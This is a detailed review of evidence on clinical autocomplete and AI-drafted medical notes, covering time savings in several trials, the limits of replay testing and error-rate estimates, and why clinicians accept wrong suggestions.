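Doctors mostly write notes at a desktop computer, where typing is faster and suggestions help less. Roy, Berlioux and colleagues (2021), in *Typing Efficiency and Suggestion Accuracy Influence the Benefits and Adoption*, tested 36 people on phones, tablets and desktop computers, and controlled the accuracy of the suggestions. They defined accuracy as the share of a phrase's characters that a person could avoid typing by accepting every correct suggestion as soon as it appeared. Very accurate suggestions made people faster on phones and tablets but not on desktop computers. Fast typists also used fewer suggestions,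 although they could have saved as many keystrokes as slow typists.

Better suggestions made people more satisfied, even where they did not make them much faster. If a hospital asks its doctors whether they like autocomplete, they may therefore say yes even if it saves them little time.

Roy and colleagues also review earlier work, including Palin and colleagues' analysis of 37,370 people, which found that those who used word suggestions typed more slowly on average. This is weak evidence that suggestions slow people down, because slow typists are more likely to use them. Venkatagiri's study of a communication aid is more useful for designing a list of suggestions for medical notes. Offering 15 suggestions instead of 5 saved keystrokes but did not make people faster, presumably because they had more to read.

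For the Boston tool, completing a term saves 7.5 keystrokes, or 1.9 seconds. The doctor saves time only if noticing the list, reading it and choosing a line take less than that. This is plausible when the right term is at the top, but the doctor may also glance at unhelpful lists. When MedKnowts opened its list, the user wanted a medical term only 43% of the time, so it opened about 1.3 unwanted lists for every wanted one.

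Suppose the doctor spends one second on each list they use and 0.3 seconds glancing at each unwanted one. These figures are invented but reasonable. The saving then falls from 8 seconds per note to about 2, or a little over a minute across 35 patients. If each list they use takes 1.5 seconds instead, the saving disappears.

The typing experiments may, however, underestimate how much time autocomplete saves doctors. People who copy a text already know what it contains and how to spell it, whereas doctors have to compose their notes and may be able to read a list of suggestions while they think. Some medical terms are also hard to spell. The least experienced scribe who used MedKnowts liked autocomplete because it made looking up spellings online unnecessary, and avoiding one search would save more time than all the keystrokes it saves in a note.

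### How often people use the list

Four scribes and one of the paper's co-authors, a physician, tested MedKnowts for a month. They used autocomplete 143 times for 234 patients, or 0.6 times per patient, compared with 4.4 times per note in the earlier Boston test. If each use saved as many keystrokes as in that test, autocomplete saved about one second of typing per patient.

One likely reason for the drop is that MedKnowts recognises most terms automatically when the user types them in full, so users could get the label, the colour and the patient's related results without choosing from the list. If so, the tool could improve the data in the record without saving much typing.

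The least experienced scribe used autocomplete 35 times for 69 patients. The most experienced used it 4 times for 33 patients and said that it was less useful to someone who already knew the terms. The least experienced scribe went from 8 uses in the second shift to 27 in the third because they had begun to insert laboratory results with it. Inserting a result probably saves more time than completing a word, since the scribe doesn't have to find the value on another page and copy it.

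Murray and colleagues could not compare MedKnowts with the hospital's usual note editor because legal restrictions prevented them from modifying the commercial product. On the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire, the scribes gave MedKnowts an average score of 83.75 out of 100, which counts as good. The questionnaire measures how easy people find a system to use, so a high score doesn't show that it saves time. Most of the scribes also said in interviews that autocomplete sped up their work, but their interviewer was the co-author who had trained them, so they may have said so partly out of politeness.

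All the scribes liked another feature that fills in standard text for the physical examination and the review of systems from terms already in the note. It may well save more time than the list. It also makes it easier to write the review of systems, much of which Berdahl and colleagues could not confirm in emergency notes.

### The Freiburg trial

The Freiburg trial is much larger, and it tested inline continuation in routine care. Its 27 junior doctors wrote 15,615 discharge letters between January 2024 and February 2025. Nobody had the tool for the first four months. Then everyone in the department could try it, and each doctor decided whether to keep using it.

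Eleven doctors kept using it, for between 45% and 90% of their letters. Another 13 tried it and stopped, and three never switched it on. These 16 became the control group. (The abstract puts the control group at 17, which doesn't fit the total of 27.)

More than half of the doctors who tried the tool gave it up, presumably because they didn't find it helpful enough. The trial's results come from those who chose to keep it, so a hospital that turned on a similar tool for everyone would probably see a smaller average gain. In a survey after the trial, users and non-users had about the same amount of training, but users were more willing to experiment with new technology and thought more highly of AI for documentation.

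Heilmeyer and colleagues measured speed in words per minute, dividing the length of the text by the time the doctor spent editing it. Users' speed rose from 39.5 to 46.7 words per minute, a gain of 7.2, while the control group's rose from 41.8 to 44.4, a gain of 2.6. Junior doctors get faster with practice, which probably explains the control group's gain and part of the users' gain. Users also started out slower, and a group that starts slow tends to move towards the average anyway, so some of their extra gain may not be due to the tool.

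The paper reports two p-values for whether users improved more than the control group, 0.045 in the text and 0.004 in the table. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real one. The text describes a linear mixed-effects model, while a note under the table describes an analysis of variance, so the numbers may come from different calculations. Both are below the usual threshold of 0.05, though 0.045 is only just below it. The larger problem is that the doctors chose their own groups, which neither p-value accounts for.

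Words per minute is also an awkward measure because doctors can write faster and still spend longer on a document if the tool leads them to write more. For example, a closing text of 60 words (an invented length) would take 91 seconds at the users' original speed and 77 at their later speed, a saving of 14 seconds. The control group's improvement would save 5 seconds on the same text, so the tool might explain the other 9. But if the suggestions lead the doctor to write 80 words instead of 60, the text takes 103 seconds at the faster speed. That is 12 seconds longer than the original, but it would still count as an improvement in the trial. Heilmeyer and colleagues warn that their results are not direct evidence that doctors spent less time on each document.

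The trial's timing was also incomplete, because the clock ran only while the doctor was in the text editor and stopped when the doctor clicked on another part of the record. It therefore missed any time doctors took to open the record and check a suggestion, as well as any time they saved when a suggestion contained a finding they would otherwise have had to look up. The trial doesn't show which was larger.

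The average acceptance rate was 30.9%, but individual doctors' rates ranged from 0.02% to 100%, so the average is a poor guide to what any one doctor will do. A doctor with a rate of 0.02% is almost certainly distracted by the grey suggested text without benefiting from it.

### Why review cycles do not measure correctness

The trial's other main measure was review cycles, the number of times a senior physician had to review a letter before approving it. The minimum is one. The average fell from 1.36 to 1.26 among users and from 1.27 to 1.23 in the control group.

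The fall among users was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.013), while the fall in the control group was not (p = 0.147). This does not show that the tool reduced the need for corrections, because a direct comparison of the two groups found no significant difference (p = 0.199). The users' average fell by 0.06 cycles more than the control group's, or six reviews per 100 letters. Users had also started with more letters sent back, so they had more room to improve.

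Even a clear difference between the groups would not show that the letters had become more accurate. A letter that gives a follow-up date of six months instead of six weeks gets the best possible score if the senior physician misses the error and approves the letter on first review. A letter with no errors scores two if the physician sends it back over a phrase they dislike. Reviewers also differ in how fussy they are, as Heilmeyer and colleagues acknowledge.

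This tool calls for particular caution because the researchers tuned the model on the clinic's own letters, so its sentences should sound much like those that senior physicians there are used to approving. The physicians could therefore return fewer letters for style without any reduction in factual errors. The familiar style could also make those errors harder to spot.

The number of review cycles is still useful for judging the workload of senior staff. Senior physicians didn't send more letters back, as they probably would have if the tool had filled the letters with obvious mistakes. But the number doesn't measure how long each review took, so a letter that needs slower reading still counts as one cycle.

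### Chest X-ray reports

The experiment by Pellegrini and colleagues has a stronger design in one respect, because it compared the same radiologists with and without suggestions. Each of the three reported all 50 X-rays both ways, in random order. Afterwards they rated from 1 to 5 whether the tool had improved their writing speed.

| Radiologist | Suggestions accepted | Writing time without suggestions | Writing time with suggestions | Change | Own rating of speed gain |
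|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 72 s | 52 s | 27% faster | 4 |
| 2 | 66% | 143 s | 127 s | 11% faster | 5 |
| 3 | 41% | 134 s | 147 s | 9% slower | 4 |

Across all three radiologists, writing time fell by 7.8%, from 114 to 105 seconds, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Only the first radiologist's gain was statistically significant. The third accepted about 3 suggestions per report and rejected about 5, so reading them may have taken more time than they saved, though three people are too few to confirm this.

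The first radiologist wrote fastest without autocomplete and still gained the most from it, which doesn't fit the pattern that Roy and colleagues found for single words. Accepting a whole phrase saves more time than accepting one word, and this radiologist, who had eight years of experience, may have recognised good phrases more quickly.

Pellegrini and colleagues also report that the tool saved 18% of the writing time on the slower half of the reports, which they take to be the more complex ones, while the quicker half took 13% longer. Part of this contrast probably arises because they sorted the reports by how long each had taken without the tool. Some reports take a long time by chance, perhaps because the radiologist lost concentration, and a second attempt will usually be faster with or without suggestions. Similarly, reports that were quick by chance will usually take longer the second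 time.

Writing time ran from the first keystroke to the last, so it left out anything the radiologists did before typing, including reviewing and correcting the list of detected findings when they used the tool. The comparison also favored the tool because radiologists working without it had no templates or automatic text.

To check quality, the researchers used software that picks out the main findings in a report and compares them with those in the original report for the same X-ray. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.40 without suggestions and 0.37 with them, a difference well within what chance could produce. With a sample this small, the study could easily have missed a real loss of accuracy, and the original reports may contain mistakes.

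### Felt savings and measured savings

The third radiologist was slower with the tool but still rated it 4 out of 5 for speed. A Stanford pilot of a tool that drafts whole notes found a similar gap between doctors' impressions and the measured times.

Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a ten-week pilot in 2025 on a 24-bed hospital unit. Every morning, 11 physicians received an email with a drafted summary of each patient's stay, which they could use in the discharge summary or ignore. They used the drafts for 57% of discharges. The physicians believed they were saving more than 10 minutes per summary, but the record system's logs showed a saving of three minutes at most.

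TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* adds that nearly a third of the physicians estimated savings of more than 15 minutes. Before the pilot, the median logged time per summary was 10.7 minutes, so by that measure a saving that large was impossible on a typical summary. The change in logged time was not statistically significant. Of the seven physicians with earlier data, five got faster and two got slower.

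The researchers' explanation is that checking and revising a draft feels like less effort than starting from nothing. This is convincing, and it fits the fall in work exhaustion scores from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, although there was no control group and two of the ten physicians who answered got worse. The logs may also miss some savings because they recorded only time spent in the discharge summary. A physician who reads a draft instead of two weeks of notes might save time elsewhere in the record.

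April Liang, a physician and co-author of the study, said the drafts had not saved her much time but had helped with complicated patients she met shortly before they went home. From one draft, she noticed a patient's anaemia, which had little to do with the hospital stay but was something the patient's regular doctors needed to know about.

Physicians commented on 100 of the drafts and reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented content in 2. They judged that 88 of the drafts could have done no harm even unedited, and rated one as likely to cause moderate harm. That draft recorded a switch from intravenous antibiotics to tablets but left out that the patient had finished the treatment course and that the tablets were to prevent a different problem. Independent reviewers later decided that it posed no risk. Correcting such drafts is part of the work that felt quick to the physicians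 but took nearly as long as before.

A tool that reduces effort without saving time can still be worth having, but a hospital should justify it by the reduced effort and not claim time savings that don't appear in its own logs. Inline continuation involves a similar trade-off between help and speed. In *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input*, Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021) found that offering several phrases at once gave people more ideas for their emails but made them less efficient. An extra idea is usually harmless in an email, but one added to a discharge letter has to be true of the patient.

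The evidence of time saved is better for ambient scribes and comes from far more people. epocrates' *AI scribe reduces charting burden, increases visits* (2026) summarises a study of 8,581 clinicians at five centres. Those who adopted a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every 8 hours of scheduled patient time, a drop of about 10%. A doctor typing 40 words a minute would save about a third as much with the Boston tool, 5 minutes a day, not counting time spent reading the list. Total time in the record system fell by only 13.4 minutes, so clinicians seem to have spent some of the saved time on other work in the system. They also saw about one more patient every two weeks.

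## What testing before launch can and cannot show

Before any clinician uses an autocomplete tool, its developers can test it by replaying old notes. They give the model what the hospital knew about a past patient when the doctor began writing, hide the doctor's note, and check how high the model ranks the terms the doctor wrote. Replay is cheap, puts no patient at risk and can cover far more notes than a live trial. Gopinath and colleagues replayed 25,000 notes, compared with 40 in their live test. Replay is a good way to choose between ranking methods, but it doesn't reliably show how often wrong terms would end up in the record.

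### How replay scores a ranking

The main score is the mean reciprocal rank. In its standard form, each search scores 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so an answer in third place scores 1/3, and the final score is the average over many searches. A note usually contains several wanted terms, which can't all come first, so Gopinath and colleagues subtract the number of wanted terms, k, from each term's rank, r, and give the term a score of 1 / max(1, r − k).

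Suppose a doctor's note mentions three past conditions, and the model had ranked hypertension 2nd, diabetes 5th and gout 13th. Hypertension scores 1 because it is in the first three places. Diabetes is two places below third and scores 1/2, and gout is ten places below third and scores 1/10. The average is 0.53. Gopinath and colleagues describe a score of 1 as meaning that the k wanted terms fill the top k places, but under their formula the average can also be 1 when one of those terms is in place k + 1.

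| Type of term | Alphabetical list | List sorted by frequency | Ranking fitted to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Symptoms | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Laboratory tests | 0.01 | 0.40 | not used |
| Medications | 0.02 | 0.02 | not used |
| All types together | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

The improvement for conditions is large, and much of it probably comes from using the patient's own record, since a simpler model that used only the triage note scored 0.09. The result for medications is poor, though the combined score of 0.29 does not show it. Sorting medications by frequency did no better than sorting them alphabetically, and picking the wrong drug from a list is one of the more dangerous errors.

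It is hard to say what a score of 0.28 means for a doctor. If every condition scored 0.28, each condition in a note with five would rank about 8th or 9th. But the average would be the same if a quarter of the conditions were at the top of the list and the rest were far down.

The score also exaggerates the benefit to the doctor, because it rates the list before anyone has typed a letter, and a couple of letters remove most of the wrong terms with either ranking. In the same replay, the doctor would have needed 2.57 keystrokes per condition with the learned ranking and 3.44 with the frequency list. In the live test, the physician needed 4.34. The notes were different, and a real doctor doesn't always notice a term as soon as it appears.

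The scores for each type were calculated as if the list opened whenever the doctor wanted a term. When the team replayed histories of present illness with the tool's actual rules, the list opened by itself for only 46% of the medical terms. Replay predicted live use quite well on this point, since about 51% of all the coded terms in the live test came from a list that had opened by itself. The share was 96% among terms the physician entered through autocomplete, but that percentage leaves out the terms the physician typed in full.

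### Why a good rank is not a safety result

Suppose the only past condition a doctor wants to record is multiple sclerosis, and the model ranks mitral stenosis first and multiple sclerosis second. Because there is only one wanted term, second place scores 1 / max(1, 2 − 1) = 1, which is a perfect score even though the wrong disease is at the top of the list.

Mean reciprocal rank depends only on how high the wanted term is listed, not on which terms are above it. If a doctor is looking for "MS", replacing the wrong term in first place with hypertension would leave the score unchanged, even though hypertension would do little harm there because the doctor is unlikely to pick it by mistake. A safety test has to check which terms appear above the right answer, especially those that share its abbreviation or first few letters.

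Old notes are also an unreliable standard for scoring suggestions. In Boston, the same dictionary lookup prepared the training notes and identified the terms in the test notes. It can't tell the two meanings of "MS" apart, so the replay could not reveal a confusion between them. A model also loses marks for suggesting a relevant condition that the doctor forgot to write down, and gains marks for suggesting symptoms that doctors habitually record without asking about them, as the observations by Berdahl and colleagues suggest some doctors do.

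Doctors' hospital summaries can follow the record loosely. *OmitEHR* (2026) reports that a language model classified only 5.9% of 2.9 million sentences from patients' notes as appearing directly in the summary the doctor wrote. Summaries have to leave things out, so a missing fact may still be important. Doctors also add facts. For *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), two senior medical students looked for unsupported statements in 100 doctor-written summaries. The paper says such statements are common and usually not errors, because doctors know things that nobody has documented.

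Replay also relies on the assumption that doctors would have written the same notes if they had seen the tool's suggestions. A doctor who would have typed "multiple sclerosis" unaided might pick "mitral stenosis" from the top of a list. No number of old notes can show how often that would happen, because doctors wrote them without seeing the suggestions.

### Asking experts to find the errors

In a fuller test, clinicians read the output, mark each error and judge how much harm it could do. Such tests are still uncommon. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies, of which only one analysed the risks to patients and only two tested the model on data from elsewhere.

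Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, offer a detailed scheme. All of them worked for Tortus AI, and the study tested prompts for the company's own product, so they had an interest in the result. They had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock primary-care consultations. Two doctors checked every sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The reviewers looked for omissions and for hallucinations, meaning statements that the transcript did not support, which they sorted into four types:

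- *Fabrication:* the note contains information that nobody mentioned.
- *Negation:* the note contradicts a relevant fact, for example by denying a symptom the patient reported.
- *Causality:* the note gives a cause for a condition without support.
- *Contextual:* the note mixes up unrelated topics.

The team classed an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They then combined the likely harm, rated on a five-step scale from minor to catastrophic, with an estimate of how often the error occurs.

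Across 450 notes, the reviewers found 191 hallucinated sentences and 1,712 omitted ones. The corresponding rates, 1.47% and 3.45%, make this gap look smaller because the first is a share of the sentences in the notes and the second a share of the far more numerous sentences in the conversations. Hallucinations were more likely to be major (44% against 17%), but there were still more major omissions (286) than major hallucinations (84).

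The choice of denominator matters even more when comparing studies. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (2025), Anderson, Mohan and colleagues tested five ambient scribes on 14 simulated visits. They checked each note against a list of key facts for the visit. On average, 26.3% of those facts were missing or wrong, and about three-quarters of the errors were omissions. So roughly 20% of key facts were missing, compared with the 3.45% of spoken sentences that Asgari and colleagues counted as omitted. Part of the gap may reflect real differences between the products, but much of it probably arises because most sentences in a consultation don't need to go in the note.

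Average severity can also mislead. Kornblith (2025) reports a review of model-written summaries of 100 emergency visits in which the average harm score was 0.57 out of 7, but three errors scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm becomes possible. Describing those three errors is more important to a safety case than reporting the average.

Reviewers should also score doctors' notes in the same way, preferably without knowing who wrote which, because a model's score could look good on its own even when doctors score higher. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from the transcripts, and these contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's notes but fewer omissions. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, model-written handoff notes averaged 4.06 out of 5 for patient safety, while physicians' notes averaged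 4.50.

All these studies tested whole drafts, and their error categories would need to change for a term list. A list can't add a fabricated blood result, and an omission only means the doctor has to type the term. Reviewers would look for the wrong disease, the right disease recorded for the wrong person, a condition the patient denied having, and a vague term where the doctor knew the precise one.

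### The Freiburg model's earlier validation

The review of 102 closing texts in Freiburg before the live trial shows that results depend heavily on the question reviewers answer. Both senior physicians judged 95 of the texts usable as they were or with minor changes. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

"Usable with minor changes" is a sensible standard for a writing aid but a weak one for safety. Correcting a follow-up date is a minor edit, but the consequences of missing the error could be serious. The published result does not include a count of smaller factual errors in the 95 texts that the physicians accepted.

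Heilmeyer and colleagues call this a blinded expert review in their 2026 paper on the live trial, but the 2024 paper describes no blinding. In the 2024 paper, the physicians looked at the doctor's text and the computer's text together and judged whether the computer's was suitable, so they presumably knew which was which. They also had only the basic data from each patient's record, which limited the errors they could detect.

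An automated comparison gave much lower figures. Heilmeyer and colleagues set aside 509 visits that took place after the last visit in the training data, to avoid testing the model on what it had already seen. They then had another language model, Claude 2, compare the generated texts with the doctors' own. The diagnosis matched in 55% of cases, the treatment in 51% and the follow-up in 43%. Two doctors can word a diagnosis differently or reasonably choose different follow-up dates, so these figures don't show that half the texts were dangerous. But the 93% approval rate doesn't show that the texts were correct either, and their true accuracy is probably somewhere between the two results.

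Neither test covered the inline suggestions that doctors later used. Text that a senior physician would accept on a calm reading may still mislead a junior doctor who sees one sentence of it while typing.

### Patients the average leaves out

A tool can do well on average and badly for the patients who most need an accurate record. Gopinath and colleagues reported their results by how common a condition is and by whether the patient had older notes, but not by age, sex or language. A hospital should report results for these groups too, because a triage note taken through an interpreter, for example, may contain less information for the model to use.

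The Boston tool's vocabulary leaves out rare diseases, and the same vocabulary determined which terms the replay counted as wanted. The tool's failure to suggest a rare disease therefore did not lower its score. The remedy is to have someone list the terms in a sample of notes by hand, without reference to the tool's vocabulary.

Whole-draft tools also tend to do best on easy cases. In *Streamlining Ophthalmic Documentation With Anonymized, Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Arens, Ngo and colleagues (2025) tested a different model at the Freiburg eye clinic. It did best on common conditions with standard treatment, such as age-related macular degeneration, and sometimes did poorly when a patient had an individual treatment plan. *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* describes a similar pattern at a Swiss hospital, where physicians who didn't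 know the source of each note gave higher ratings to notes on simpler cases. A random test sample will consist mostly of such cases, so a hospital should add difficult ones and report their results separately.

### Running the tool silently

In a silent run, the tool works on live patient data and stores its suggestions without showing them to doctors. This can uncover problems that replay misses, because an old record is complete, while a live one may lack a blood result that arrives an hour later. The hospital can also measure delays at busy times and check whether the tool loads the right patient's history. Reviewers can then compare the suggestions with notes that the tool has not influenced.

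The nearest published example is a study by Arens and colleagues, though their doctors did see the output. Over about six months in 2023, physicians rated closing texts in separate software, using anonymised data from real patients, so no text could enter a record. Of 769 ratings, 50% were "helpful" or "excellent" and 25% were "disturbing". In a more detailed review by four physicians, the reviewer fully agreed that the text was formally correct in 118 of 186 ratings but that it was medically correct in only 43, so polished wording is a poor guide to whether the content is right.

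OpenAI has since withdrawn the model behind that study, so the ratings no longer describe anything a hospital could install. Other test results can become outdated less noticeably. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* describes a Dutch hospital's evaluation of a drafting tool from Epic. Epic chose and maintained the underlying model, and the hospital could not change it. Changing the prompt can also affect errors. When Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 extract a list of facts before writing each note, 25 notes contained 25 major hallucinations, compared with 4 under a simpler prompt. A safety case should therefore specify the exact version the hospital tested and which changes require a new test.

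A silent run can't measure how doctors respond to a wrong suggestion. To measure that, the hospital has to plant errors in test cases and record what share of them doctors accept.

### How many clean notes are enough

If reviewers check n notes written with the tool and find no harmful error, the 95% upper limit on the true share of notes with such an error is roughly 3/n. When errors in different notes are independent and the true share is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the p that makes this chance 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so np is about 3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three" for samples larger than 30.

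The paper on the live test in Boston reports no count of harmful errors in the physician's 40 notes. If experts had checked all 40 and found none, the upper limit on the share of notes with a harmful error would be 3/40, or 7.5%. In a department with 55,000 visits a year, that is about 4,100 notes. The true number could be far lower, but 40 notes would be too few to show it.

To bring the limit down to one harmful error per 1,000 notes, the hospital would need to review 3,000 notes and find no such errors. If reviewers found one, the limit would rise to about 1.6 per 1,000, and the hospital would need to review about 4,700 notes in total, with no further harmful errors, to bring it back down to one.

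The same test looks more reassuring when the limit is calculated per term instead of per note. The 40 notes contained about 335 coded terms, so the limit would be 0.9% of terms. But the physician entered only about 178 of them through autocomplete, which raises the limit to 1.7% for accepted suggestions. A safety case has to state whether its limit applies to notes, all coded terms or only accepted suggestions.

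The calculation also assumes that the notes represent future use. One physician wrote all 40 over two shifts, so even a perfect result would reveal little about a tired colleague who types differently. The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for drug trials, but subgroups soon become too small to rule out a high error rate. The Dutch evaluation covered 292 cases from 16 departments, or about 18 per department. If reviewers found no harmful errors in 18 cases, the rate in that department could still be as high as 15%. Asgari and colleagues reported no major omissions in the 25 notes from one of their best prompts, so the rate could still be as high as 11%. On their own scale, anything above 10% is a medium likelihood.

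Reviewers miss errors as well. In one comparison in *CARE* (2026), two clinicians checked the same 228 sentences from medical summaries. One marked 12 as unsupported and the other marked 6, but both marked only 4 of the same sentences. If reviewers catch half of all harmful errors, the upper limit on the error rate doubles, so harmful errors could still occur in up to 15% of notes even if reviewers found none in a sample of 40.

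Hospitals can afford large reviews, but only up to a certain size. Asgari and colleagues paid their doctors £5 per note. At that rate, having two reviewers check 3,000 notes would cost £30,000, not counting the senior clinician who settles disagreements. Testing to a limit of one in 10,000 would cost ten times as much, and the hospital might have to pay again after a major update.

Asgari and colleagues suggest using language models for a first pass of the checking while clinicians inspect a sample. But errors missed by a model would weaken the limit just as those missed by a doctor do. In the *OmitEHR* study, which tested whether a summary reflected a given sentence, kappa was 0.65 between two clinicians but only 0.45 and 0.41 between GPT-5-mini and each clinician. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) identifies omissions as a particular weakness of automated graders. A hospital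 that relies on a model for checking should first test it on notes with known errors, including missing facts, and adjust the limit for the share it misses.

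## Why clinicians accept wrong suggestions

A doctor who accepts a suggestion is usually thinking about the current patient or the next one, not looking for errors as a study's reviewers do. Errors can be accepted in several ways. A doctor who knows that a woman has multiple sclerosis may make a slip and select "mitral stenosis". A doctor who has never met her may find "mitral stenosis" plausible and accept it. A doctor may also accept a list of past conditions that are all correct without noticing that multiple sclerosis is missing.

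In a slip, the doctor accepts a suggestion without ever believing it, so the error isn't automation bias. Rereading the note will probably reveal the slip, but a doctor who found a wrong term plausible the first time may well find it plausible again. Rereading helps even less when a term is missing, because there is no wrong word to notice.

### Hitting the wrong line

The clearest accounts of slips come from systems for ordering and dispensing drugs, where staff type a few letters and pick from a list. *Fatal Medication Errors Can Result When Drug Entry Fields Populate*, a 2021 warning from the American patient-safety organisation ECRI, gives the example of typing "met", which can bring up methylphenidate, methadone, metolazone, methotrexate, metformin and metronidazole. These drugs treat conditions as different as attention deficit disorder, cancer and diabetes. The abbreviation "ctx" can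 bring up both cyclophosphamide, a cancer drug sold as Cytoxan, and ceftriaxone, an antibiotic.

Staff have made such mistakes. NABP, the association of American pharmacy boards, lists mix-ups between the painkiller tramadol and the antidepressant trazodone. Popular Science's *At US hospitals, a drug mix-up is just a few keystrokes away* describes a nurse who took ketorolac from a dispensing cabinet in 2019 instead of the anaesthetic ketamine. The nurse had typed only three letters, and the two names differ at the fourth. Ketorolac can cause bleeding, and the patient needed treatment for it.

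The Institute for Safe Medication Practices thinks wrong selections may now be at least as common as errors from handwritten orders, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Top 10 medication hazards of 2019 include selecting wrong drug*. This judgement is about drug orders and includes no rate that a hospital could apply to notes.

ISMP's *Call to Action* (2024) repeats the institute's advice that staff type at least five letters when they search a dispensing cabinet for a drug that isn't yet on the patient's list. Five letters are enough to separate all six of the "met" drugs, but not hydromorphone, hydrocodone and hydroxyzine, two strong opioids and an antihistamine that all begin with "hydro". ISMP cites work by Flynn, Mieure and Myers, who looked for the most similar pair of names in each of many real drug lists. Most often, that pair shared its first 14 characters. Among high-alert drugs,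 which do the most harm when misused, the most similar pair usually shared its first 6.

The short searches that lead to these slips are also how autocomplete saves typing. In the live test of the Boston tool, the physician pressed an average of 4.32 keys per term. Requiring at least five letters would raise that to about six, counting the key that accepts the term, and would make "htn" impossible to find. The Boston list also gets shorter with each letter typed, so the top suggestion can change after the doctor looks at it and before they press the key to accept it.

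Slips in notes should still be easier to catch than slips at a cabinet, because the wrong word appears in front of someone who knows what they meant to write, and nobody has yet given the patient anything. The exceptions are terms that look the same in the note, such as the two meanings of "MS", and pairs of drugs that could both suit the patient. For example, tramadol and trazodone are both plausible for someone with back pain who sleeps badly. The Boston ranking also helps least with drug names, for which it did no better than alphabetical order in replay.

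### When the right answer is missing from the list

Levy, Agrawal (who had also worked on the Boston tool) and colleagues tested what people do when a list of suggestions lacks the right answer in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021). The 18 participants came from nine American medical institutions. Levy and colleagues call them clinicians, but only four had graduated from medical school. The others were six fourth-year and eight third-year students.

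The participants labelled intensive-care notes that other people had written. They highlighted a phrase that referred to a clinical concept, then chose its code from a vocabulary of more than 400,000. For example, they had to work out that "carbo" meant carboplatin, a cancer drug. Labelling is harder than using autocomplete in that respect, because a doctor writing a note doesn't have to guess what the author meant, but choosing from a list is much the same in both.

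Five participants had only a search box. Six also saw a list of ten recommended codes for each phrase they highlighted. The other seven saw the same list, but the researchers had secretly removed the right code for a quarter of the phrases that did not directly match a name in the vocabulary. The intact list contained a right code 83% of the time and the altered list 73%. Everyone first practised on examples with about the same share of wrong recommendations as the real task, so they had a chance to learn how far to trust the list.

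The lists cut the median time to label a phrase from 6 seconds to 3. People took 2 seconds when the right code was on the list and 10 seconds when the model had failed to find it, the same time that people without a list took on those phrases. The table gives the share of phrases for which participants searched beyond the list.

| Type of phrase | Searched, with the intact list | Searched, with the flawed list |
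|---|---|---|
| Right code on both lists | 17% | 17% |
| Right code on neither list | 85% | 82% |
| Right code removed from the flawed list | 15% | 73% |

The participants clearly didn't just accept the first suggestion. They searched for 82% or more of the phrases that the model could not handle, presumably because those phrases looked hard. But when the researchers removed the code for a phrase that the model would normally get right, participants searched only 73% of the time. They seem to have judged whether the model should get the phrase right, as well as whether the correct code was there.

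Their accuracy fell much more than the gap between 73% and 82% would suggest. Participants with the flawed list found the phrase and coded it correctly in 53% of these cases, compared with 76% in each of the other groups. One of those groups had no list, so for these phrases a list without the right answer was worse than no list. Failure to search can explain nearly all of the loss. If people who searched did as well as people without a list, and people who didn't search were always wrong, the expected score would be 0.73 × 76%, or about 55%.

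Some participants concluded that the vocabulary had no code for a phrase, such as "diastolic CHF", a common kind of heart failure, in one participant's case. Others settled for a similar term, such as "ultrasonography" for "echo", when a search would have found "echocardiogram".

Across all phrases, the group with the flawed list got a median of 76% right, the same as the group without a list, and took half the time. A hospital that looked only at this median would conclude that the flawed list was harmless.

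The Boston tool can create the same situation when a patient has a rare disease that is missing from its vocabulary, because a doctor who has found the right term on the list all morning has good reason to expect it there again. Unlike the participants, though, doctors can ignore the list and use their own words.

### Trusting a code that sounds right

For the second stage, Levy and colleagues had software highlight phrases and assign codes in advance. Participants could accept each code with one click, change it or discard it. Three people worked without these pre-filled codes, four had them in plain form, five had them with confidence flags, and five had them with extra mistakes mixed in. (These groups add up to 17, although Levy and colleagues report that all 18 people took part.) The pre-filled codes covered 76% of the phrases that needed one, and 85% of the codes were right.

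Participants accepted the right codes more than 99% of the time, but the median participant also accepted 17% of the wrong ones unchanged. Most accepted between 10% and 20% of the wrong codes, though one accepted 8% and another 58%. The person who accepted 58% had scored above average for their group in the first stage, and the person who accepted 8% had scored below average. A hospital therefore can't assume that its most capable doctors will be the least likely to accept wrong suggestions.

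The software coded one patient's persistent cough as "persistence", which in the vocabulary means mental perseverance, and ten participants accepted it. Six accepted "balloon dilatation", a procedure, for "apical ballooning", an abnormal shape of the heart. The participants who accepted these codes seem to have relied on the name alone, although the screen showed what type of concept each code was and a button opened its definition.

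People who saw the software's confidence flags accepted wrong codes about as often as people who didn't. The software marked about a third of its codes as low-confidence, with an exclamation point on a red background, and gave the rest a star. Of the starred codes, 90% were right, compared with 70% of the others. Some people said they had paid the symbols little attention. That may have been reasonable, because checking a low-confidence code would usually have found no error. With only five people in the group, the study could also have missed a modest benefit.

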